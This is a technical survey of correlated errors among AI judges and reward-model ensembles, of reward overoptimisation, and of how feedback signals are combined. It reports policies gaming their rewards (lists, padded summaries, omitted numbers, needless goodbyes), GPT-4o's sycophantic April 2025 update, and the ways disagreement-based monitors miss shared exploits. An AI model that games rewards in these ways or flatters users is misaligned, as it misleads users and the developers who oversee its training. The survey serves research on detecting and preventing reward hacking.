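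Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the experiment a small classroom project with inadequate testing, and argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They also said that their own experiments had given different results.

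Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed Avizienis's published definition of the method, and that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The latest UCLA study had counted identical faults but, as far as they could find, had never tested whether failures were independent. Counting identical faults can miss shared failures, because programs can fail on the same input through faults that look unrelated. Knight and Leveson's best evidence came from a NASA study of 20 other programs, which also rejected independence and whose team included one of the critics, John Kelly. The objection about scale still has some force, since Knight and Leveson's programs were only a few hundred lines long and students wrote them. They limited their conclusion to this one application.

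Their figures show that voting helped a great deal. A single program failed on about 700 cases per million, while a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, using five agent systems, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million for one program to 131 for a majority of three, and 68% of all possible trios never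 failed.

Developers can't always check for independence in this way. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when they are extremely rare. If two feedback sources each err on 0.1% of outputs and their errors are independent, both should err on about one output in a million, and a developer would need several million gold labels to test this.

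### Correlation among language models

Like the students, AI models tackle the same problems separately, but they may share code, training text and methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 349 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random guessing among the wrong answers. Across 71 models on another, it was 60%, compared with 33.3%. These figures are not values of *r*, because they leave out the questions that only one of the two models got wrong.

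**Developer.** Using models from different companies can do little to make their errors more independent. Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same model family and 0.39 for judges from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of independent judges from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Family made a larger difference in *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 models that answer questions about images, where the correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them.

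Many models are modified versions of an existing one. Kim and colleagues found that a shared base architecture raised agreement on errors by 7.6 points. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model, changing only the random seed. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

The effect of shared training data is harder to isolate. *Three Ceilings* cites work that attributes correlated errors to overlapping training text, similar alignment methods and distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* lists several possible causes of the errors its language models and decision models had in common, including shared training, overly literal reading and a reluctance to give top marks, but its data cannot separate these causes.

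**Capability.** More accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that two models give the same answer, and c_exp is what that probability would be for independent models of the same accuracy. Correcting for chance matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

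Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern among models judging which of two responses was better. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.20 among five small open-weight models and 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

The stronger judges make fewer shared errors in total, even though their errors are more highly correlated. For two judges with the same error rate *p* and error correlation *r*, the probability that both are wrong is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). The three strong judges were wrong on about 8% of pairs, so the probability that two of them are both wrong is 4.8%. The small models were wrong on about 34%, which makes the probability 16%. A developer is still better off with the strong judges, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if their errors were independent.

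Judges can also share errors with the model they are grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, they overstated the accuracy of weaker models because wrong answers that matched the key were counted as correct. In Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), which covers 18 models from six families, also links stronger dependence between models to judges that approve too much.

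People's errors seem to be less correlated than AI models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical of human forecasters. Kohli estimated that ten human labels count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. This estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, so it accounts for hard items but not for habits that some annotators share.

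The following table applies the effective-number formula to these correlations. The last column gives 1/r, the upper limit on the effective number of independent sources, however many similar sources are added.

| Study | Sources | Average correlation | Effective number | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five open-weight models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
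| Kohli | Nine judges from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three of the strongest models | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Three forecasting models | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Judges' errors can overlap little and still be correlated. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. If overlap means the errors that two judges share divided by all the errors that either makes, two independent judges that are each wrong on 10% of items would overlap by only 5.3%. Whether 16.1% is low therefore depends on how often these judges were wrong. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was often too strict and the other two too lenient. This difference is still useful, because a strict judge may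 reject an output that a lenient one accepts.

Pairing strong judges with weak ones also lowers the correlation between their errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the strongest models and the small open-weight ones. But with a weak second judge, reviewers would find more mistakes and waste far more time rechecking correct verdicts. If a strong judge errs on 8% of pairs, a second strong judge with a correlation of 0.56 would contradict about 40% of its errors and 3.5% of its correct verdicts. A weak judge that errs on 34% of pairs, with a correlation of 0.07, would contradict about 55% of the errors but also a third of the correct verdicts.

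### What an average correlation can hide

The effective number of sources describes the variance of their average but doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. Suppose three sources are each wrong half the time and every pair of errors has a correlation of zero, so the effective number is three. If either none or exactly two of them are wrong on each item, with all four combinations equally likely, the majority is wrong 75% of the time, though the three are never all wrong together. If instead either exactly one or all three are wrong, again with four equally likely combinations, the majority is wrong only 25% of the time, but in those cases all three sources agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

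Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the models in a group fail together. This rate matters because no vote or other method of selecting one of the models' answers can be right when they are all wrong. All 67 models Chen tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1%. The size of the gap is uncertain with only 17 such questions, but the gap remained when Chen fitted each pair of models separately.

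Hossain and colleagues found a case where the average is misleading. They left the votes of ten judges unchanged but reversed the reference answer on up to 20% of response pairs. To simulate a weakness shared by only some of the panel, they chose pairs where judges biased towards the first or second position had already backed the response that the reversal made wrong. At 20%, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, yet only 79.1% of the best-supported verdicts were right. A developer who watched only the effective number would have thought the panel had become more independent.

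### The effect on disagreement flags

In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 outputs sway source A, and source B disagrees with A on 180 of them. Suppose instead that 60% of those 200 outputs also fool B. True flags fall from 180 to 80, and the other 120 outputs pass both sources. Ordinary disagreements still produce 1,470 flags, so 80 of the 1,550 flags, or 5.2%, now involve sway, compared with 10.9% before.

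When one of two capable judges is wrong, the other could realistically also be wrong about 60% of the time. If both judges have error rate p and their errors have correlation r, this probability is p + r(1 − p). For the three strong judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, it is 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60%. That figure describes ordinary mistakes, and training against the judges could raise it.

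The total number of flags also becomes less useful as a warning. The excess over the usual 1,500 or so shrinks from 150 to 50, and chance alone would produce an excess that large in about one batch in twelve.

Adding a source C that also misses 60% of the swayed outputs helps only if it misses different ones from B. If its misses are independent of B's, at least one of B and C disagrees with A on 128 of the 200 swayed outputs. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the number is 104, and if C misses exactly the same outputs as B, it stays at 80. C also adds false flags, which rise from 1,470 to about 2,720 if C disagrees with A on 15% of the other outputs, independently of B.

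A different kind of source would catch many more of the swayed outputs. If C missed only 10% of them, independently of B, then B and C together would flag 188, with the same number of false flags. An answer key might achieve this when the outputs get their high scores through flattery.

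## Ensembles of reward models

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers often can't add a different kind of feedback source. They can still train several reward models, called an ensemble, and score every output with all of them. The ensemble's members are easy to produce and compare, but they usually learn from the same human choices, so they may well make the same mistakes.

### Building the members

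To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model that has finished pretraining, its initial training on text, and add an output layer that produces a single number. They then fine-tune it on raters' choices between two responses to the same prompt. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

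Here r(x, y) is the score for response *y* to prompt *x*. Equal scores predict that raters will split evenly, and a lead of one point predicts that 73% will prefer the higher-scoring response.

The simplest way to get different members is to repeat the fine-tuning with new random seeds. The seed sets the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the training pairs. A developer could also give each member a different share of the pairs, but each would then learn from fewer examples. Repeating the pretraining produces more varied members but costs much more. Starting from several companies' base models avoids that cost, but models from different companies still share many errors, as the last section showed.

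### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the scores R₁ to R_k of *k* members into one reward:

- the mean, (1/k) Σ R_i
- the minimum, min R_i
- the mean minus a penalty, (1/k) Σ R_i − λ × (variance of the R_i)

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement.

Suppose three members score three responses. Response A is sound. Response B exploits a weakness in the first member, and response C exploits a weakness that all three share.

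| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 0.007 | 2.00 |
| B | 4.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 2.03 | 1.0 | 1.936 | 1.07 |
| C | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.00 | 2.9 | 0.007 | 3.00 |

The mean ranks B slightly ahead of A, because one inflated score outweighs two low ones. The minimum ranks A ahead of B, as does the penalised mean for any λ above about 0.017. But C comes first under every rule, and its variance is identical to A's, so a disagreement flag can't separate C from A either.

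The variance penalty limits the reward for exploiting a single member but doesn't remove it. If two members give the same score and the third exceeds them by *g*, the mean rises by g/3 and the variance is 2g²/9. The net gain is

g/3 − 2λg²/9

which is greatest at g = 3/(4λ), where it equals 1/(8λ). With λ = 0.5, a policy can gain at most 0.25 points this way. With λ = 0.1, it can gain 1.25. The minimum allows no such gain as long as one member doesn't overrate the response.

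The cautious rules can also penalise a good response, as taking the lower score did with the blunt answer about the Great Wall. An excellent response D might score 3.0, 3.2 and 1.0 because the third member underrates it. Its mean of 2.4 is still higher than A's, but both cautious rules rank it below A.

These rules also assume that the members use the same scale. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't guarantee this. It uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to all of a member's scores for a prompt doesn't change its predictions. If the third member added 5 points to every response in the table, the minimum would no longer depend on it, and the members would seem to disagree seriously about A. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small term to the training objective that pushes the sum of the two scores in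 each pair towards zero. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows that matching the members' overall averages can still leave offsets on individual prompts, which inflate the measured disagreement.

### Overoptimisation

Testing these rules requires measuring true quality throughout training, and human labels are too expensive for that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its preferences as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used 90% of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time and used the gold model only to measure the result.

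The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once people make it their target.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the policy's probabilities for different responses have moved from their starting values. They studied reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score follows

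R_bon(d) = d(α − βd)

for best-of-*n* and

R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d)

for reinforcement learning. The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the policy is no better than when it started. In the second, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

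Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Data had a less regular effect than size, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the study gave no explicit law for the effect of data. Larger and smaller policies peaked at almost the same distance.

The fall in the gold score also tells us something about the proxy's errors. Suppose the proxy score were the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score would then partly select for lucky noise, and each extra point of proxy score would bring an average true gain of

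Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances were equal, the gold score would rise half as fast as the proxy score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or something other than noise is involved, such as outputs on which the proxy is systematically wrong.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy directly on preference pairs, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits their results when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

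### Ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds

Coste and colleagues used the same design to test ensembles. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and their policy 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five members, most often with 44 million parameters each. The members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. In some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels, because human raters disagree roughly that often.

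In best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model, and by about 75% with flipped labels. Ensembles using the minimum or the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation in either case, but those using the mean did with flipped labels, as the example of response B would suggest.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test, in which the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. The researchers then added a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. A weight of 0.01 stopped the remaining overoptimisation without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably reduced the policy's final performance. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from its first four members,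 and a fifth added little.

These results probably overstate how well ensembles work. The members were trained on the gold model's preferences, which counted as the truth even if they were biased, so the only wrong labels were the random flips. Human raters also make consistent mistakes, such as favouring long answers, and every member trained on their choices can learn the same bias.

### Ensembles with different pretraining

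Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and varied the pretraining as well. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Each version had a different random seed, which also determined what part of the training text it saw. They then fine-tuned every version five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

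On ordinary test data, the 25 models performed almost equally well. The largest ones, for example, predicted people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models often disagreed on which output was best. Given 64 summaries of the same post, two models with the same pretraining ranked the same one first 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two models with different pretraining.

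The models also overrated the summaries they picked. A model gave its own picks an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning gave those summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Comparing a model's scores with those of a model with different pretraining therefore exposed 0.53 points of overrating, while comparing them with those of a model that differed only in fine-tuning exposed 0.25.

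This greater diversity led to better policies. The table below gives results for ensembles that used the mean. The first column of figures shows how often the summary that the largest reward models chose from 64 candidates beat one from the original policy. The other two columns show the quality of a chat assistant trained by reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models. All of these measurements come from T5-XXL, a much larger reward model with 11 billion parameters.

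| Reward used for selection or training | Summaries: win rate | Assistant: score with KL weight 0.05 | Assistant: score with KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five members, different fine-tuning only | 87.3% | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five members, different pretraining | 90.0% | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Halving the KL weight let the policy move further from its starting point, and quality fell in all three cases. Using reward models with different pretraining made the fall much smaller but didn't prevent it. With the largest reward models, both kinds of ensemble still improved the assistant at the lowest KL weight tested, with similar scores of 2.65 and 2.56.

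T5-XXL learned from the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't been trained on those data, to compare outputs. These comparisons confirmed the advantage of ensembles but revealed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning.

The choice of scoring rule mattered less than in Coste and colleagues' experiments. The mean was usually best or close to it, although the cautious rules did slightly better with the smallest models on summaries. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* found no clearly best rule either. Afrin and Shihab had five reward models from three families choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics questions. The mean picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the questions, the minimum and the variance penalty for 10.8%, and the best single model for 7.5%,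 with wide margins of error. About 37% of the questions had at least one correct answer among the 32, so every rule missed most of the questions it could have got right.

### Exploits that every member rewards

Response C has real counterparts. Eisenstein and colleagues identified several habits that policies developed during training and that ensembles failed to prevent:

- The chat assistant began to answer in lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, whether raters had preferred or rejected them, but the share rose to roughly 50% with the ensemble and with three of its five members.
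- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original. Raters had only a slight preference for longer summaries.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

The researchers suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from their training examples. Training a policy can move its responses far from those examples, where all the ensemble's members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

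Ensemble members from different model families can fail together too. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with four language models as evaluators, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average log-probability they assigned to the answer "Yes" when assessing a solution. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the model being trained, so the panel was less independent than the mix of families suggests.

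Afrin and Shihab's analysis shows how quickly a harder search can use up the benefit of averaging. Suppose the ensemble's average error varies between candidate responses with variance *v*, and large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. If the ensemble picks the best of *K* candidates, its expected overestimate of the winner is at most

√(2v log K)

apart from any error that affects all the candidates equally. Four reward models in their experiments had an effective number of about 1.5. Compared with a single model, this reduces *v* by a third and the bound by 18%. Raising *K* from 32 to 181 brings the bound back to where it was. The true effective number may be higher than 1.5, because the researchers measured errors against another learned model, and that model's own mistakes look like errors that all the members share.

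### Cheaper ensembles and weight averaging

Five separate members need about five times as much memory and computation as one. A design that uses less of both gives a single network several output layers, each producing its own score. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a network with three output layers led to gold scores similar to those from three full reward models. Another option is for members to share one model, with each adding its own small set of trainable weights, called a LoRA adapter. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters protected against reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers.

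Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, go further and merge the members into one model. They fine-tune *M* reward models from the same pretrained model, with different data orders, settings and starting checkpoints. They then average the models' weights φ_i, the numbers that determine how each network behaves:

φ_WARM = (1/M) Σ φ_i

Averaging the members' weights would give exactly the same result as averaging their scores if a reward model's score were a linear function of its weights. Neural networks aren't linear in their weights, and averaging the weights of two unrelated networks generally doesn't work. It works here because fine-tuning moves the members only a limited distance from their common starting point. A model partway between two members is then at least as accurate as the corresponding weighted average of their accuracies.

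In tests on summarisation, a policy trained with the merged model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. Quality still eventually declined in long training runs, but merging more members delayed the decline. Ramé and colleagues also found that averaging the members' weights was more robust to mislabelled training pairs than averaging their scores. Each member memorises such pairs differently, and averaging the weights keeps mainly what the members have in common, whereas averaging the scores preserves the memorised mistakes.

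For cross-checking, however, the merged model has a serious drawback, because it gives each response only one score. In the earlier example, a developer would see one number for B and couldn't tell that it came from a high score and two low ones. Running the original members separately would reveal the disagreement, but it would also bring back the extra computation that merging was meant to avoid. Merging also requires members that share their pretraining, which rules out the kind of variety that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

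### Disagreement as a detector

An ensemble can improve a policy on average even if it can't identify which outputs exploit one of its members. There is good evidence that members disagree more as training goes on. When Coste and colleagues used the mean as the reward, the variance among members almost tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less and less on how to rank responses as training went on, especially when their pretraining differed. A developer could therefore monitor the average variance as a general warning, much like the total number of flags in the earlier example.

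The warning becomes harder to interpret if the variance is also part of the reward. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, Coste and colleagues saw the variance increase by only about 20%. The policy also performed better, so the low variance was partly a good sign. But a policy can keep the variance low by writing responses like A or C.

Evidence about individual outputs is much weaker. Afrin and Shihab describe an early experiment by Gleave and Irving (2022), who used disagreement within an ensemble to choose which responses people should label next. This worked no better than choosing at random, and the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. One likely reason is that all the members came from the same pretrained model. In three pairs of training runs, Afrin and Shihab similarly selected prompts on which reward models disagreed. The average gain over random selection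 was 0.023 points, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the result is inconclusive.

Neither experiment measured how well disagreement detects exploited rewards. No published study appears to report both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for it, even though the 2023 experiments already had the ensembles, the policies that exploited them and the stronger model needed to judge the results.

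The detection rate would depend heavily on the mix of exploits. Suppose a threshold flags 90% of responses like B and 10% of sound ones. It will also flag about 10% of responses like C, since their scores are no more scattered than those of sound responses. If half of the exploits are like B and half like C, the detection rate is 50%. If training against a cautious rule removes most of the exploits like B, so that 90% of those remaining are like C, the rate drops to 18%. The false-alarm rate stays at 10%, so a developer who measured only false alarms wouldn't notice the change.

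*RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark, measured such rates for single language models that read a response and rate how suspicious it is. GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3% of harmless responses, compared with 2.2% for a Gemini model and 3.5% for a Qwen model. At these rates, GPT-5 Nano would wrongly flag about 3,460 of the 9,800 ordinary outputs in the earlier example, and the Gemini model about 216.

Other methods look for signs of exploitation that don't depend on disagreement between members. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, but designs the uncertainty estimate to pick out responses unlike those the policy normally writes, where a reward model is least reliable. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to find exploits in a fixed reward model and another, the auditor, to recognise them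 from the reward model's internal activity. During the policy's training, the auditor reduces the reward for responses that look like exploits. Such an auditor might catch response C even though all three members score it highly, provided the first model had found similar exploits for it to learn from.

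## Combining human ratings, AI judges and verifiers in one reward

The models in a reward-model ensemble are all trained to predict the same thing, but many training runs mix sources that measure different things, such as users' ratings, an AI judge's rubric score and a test suite. The developer needs a rule for combining these scores into one reward. That rule determines what the policy learns when the sources conflict, and whether anyone can still see the conflict afterwards.

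### Weighted sums

The usual rule is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the users' ratings have weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The two are equal at w = 3/7, or about 0.43. Above that weight, the flattering answer wins.

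| User weight | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

In general, if the honest answer scores *a* higher on the main reward and users rate the flattering one *b* higher, the threshold is a/(a + b). Training can lower this threshold. For example, if the policy finds a flattering answer that users rate 1.0 and that still scores 0.5 on the main reward, the threshold drops to 0.375. A weight of 0.4 on user ratings, which favoured honesty at the start of the run, now favours flattery, even though the developer has changed nothing.

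A weighted sum hides disagreement between sources. With equal weights, the flattering answer gets a reward of 0.70, the same as an answer that both sources rated 0.70. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that GRPO with a weighted sum treats responses with the same total the same way, however different their separate scores are. A developer who stores the separate scores can still find the conflict, but it doesn't affect the training update.

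When the sources favour different answers, the answers' total rewards are close, and GRPO's normalisation magnifies the small differences. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that this turns noise into disproportionately large advantages. For example, at a user weight of 0.4, the two answers differ by 0.02 but receive advantages of +1 and −1. An error of slightly more than 0.05 in one user score would swap the advantages.

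When two sources give exactly opposite scores, adding the scores cancels the signal from both. If the answer key and the user each give a pass (1) or a fail (0) in the Great Wall example, the three correct answers each get 1 from the key and 0 from the user, and the flattering answer gets 0 from the key and 1 from the user. All four totals are 1, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

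*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalising each reward separately within the group and then adding the results. This preserves distinctions that GRPO loses, such as whether a response beats a rival on one reward or on two. In the paper's experiments, it raised accuracy on a competition mathematics test by up to 6.3 percentage points. However, it does not settle conflicts between rewards. If one reward passes the first two of three responses and the other passes only the third, each reward's advantages are non-zero but are exact negatives of the other's. With equal weights they add up to zero, although the paper suggests that the method would give non-zero advantages in this case. The same happens with the four Great Wall answers.

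Separate normalisation can even favour a new exploit. Suppose two of four answers are correct but disliked, the third is wrong but flattering, and the fourth is wrong and disliked. The first three each have a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. With separate normalisation, each correct answer gets 1 − 0.58 = 0.42 and the flattering one gets −1 + 1.73 = 0.73. The flattering answer scores higher because it is the only one that pleased the user. Rarer successes get larger advantages, and exploits are usually rare when a policy first finds them.

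### A weighted sum with real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta tested different weights for user feedback on a deployed chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict whether a response would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users attach to only about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, all with a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, but with a Love weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

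| Love weight | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The word "bye" appears in the table because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received a heart. The model with the highest Love weight began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every turn. Both Love-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

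The highest weight was the best when judged by Love reactions alone. The trial measured the same reaction that the training reward predicted, so it could confirm that the prediction worked but not that the responses were better. The separate helpfulness score showed that responses were less helpful at that weight. The Love model also penalised appropriate refusals, because users seldom reward them. Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract this.

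Their design also hid conflicts by having each reward model score responses to its own set of prompts. A clash between Love and helpfulness therefore showed up in the finished model's behaviour, not as two conflicting scores for one response. They found that trying several weights was effective at limiting the problem, but for the goodbyes they suggest counting the Love score only when helpfulness is high.

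### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's flattery problem arose from a similar addition. OpenAI often tests small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of these changes was the new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

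None of the pre-launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. The expert testers didn't explicitly report it either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had only a few subjective doubts to weigh against good evaluations and a favourable user trial, so it chose to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

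OpenAI could directly establish what it had changed, what its tests showed, what the testers reported and how it made the decision. It is less certain about the cause, calling its explanation an "early assessment" and writing that each change "may have played a part". It believes that the main reward signal weakened and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect. Its account includes no reward weights and no training run that left out only the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed.

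Simple arithmetic shows that the explanation is plausible. In the earlier example, the main reward, with a weight of 1, scores the honest answer 0.3 higher than the flattering one. A new signal that scores the flattering answer 0.4 higher and has a weight of 0.4 offsets only 0.16 of that lead. A second such signal brings the total to 0.32, so the flattering answer now gets the higher reward. A developer who tested each signal alone would have approved both. The actual changes to memory and data may not have worked through the reward at all, so this example illustrates only how changes that are safe individually can combine badly.

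The disagreement became visible at the launch review because the testers' comments had not gone into any average, but OpenAI had no rule for handling it. It has since committed to adding tests for sycophancy and to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good.

### A verifier as a gate

A gate makes one score conditional on another. Liu and colleagues write the conditional reward as

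r_k if r_l ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

where *r_l* is the score with priority and *t* is the threshold. They recommend this when one goal is much easier than another, because a policy often pursues the easy goal whatever the weights are.

If users' ratings count only when the main reward is at least 0.7, the flattering answer in the earlier example loses its user score of 0.9, and the honest answer wins at every user weight. But the gate also makes the main reward a more valuable target, because a flattering answer that raises its main score from 0.5 to 0.7 also recovers its whole user score. It then beats the honest answer at any user weight above 0.2.

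When a verifier gates the reward, the policy can't get past it with persuasive wording, but the other graders can't correct the verifier's mistakes. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested several graders on 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to check automatically. The strictest rule-based checker accepted only 10.1% of the correct answers and 0.3% of the wrong ones. The best accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and no wrong ones. A reward model with a low threshold accepted 91.7% of the correct answers, but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

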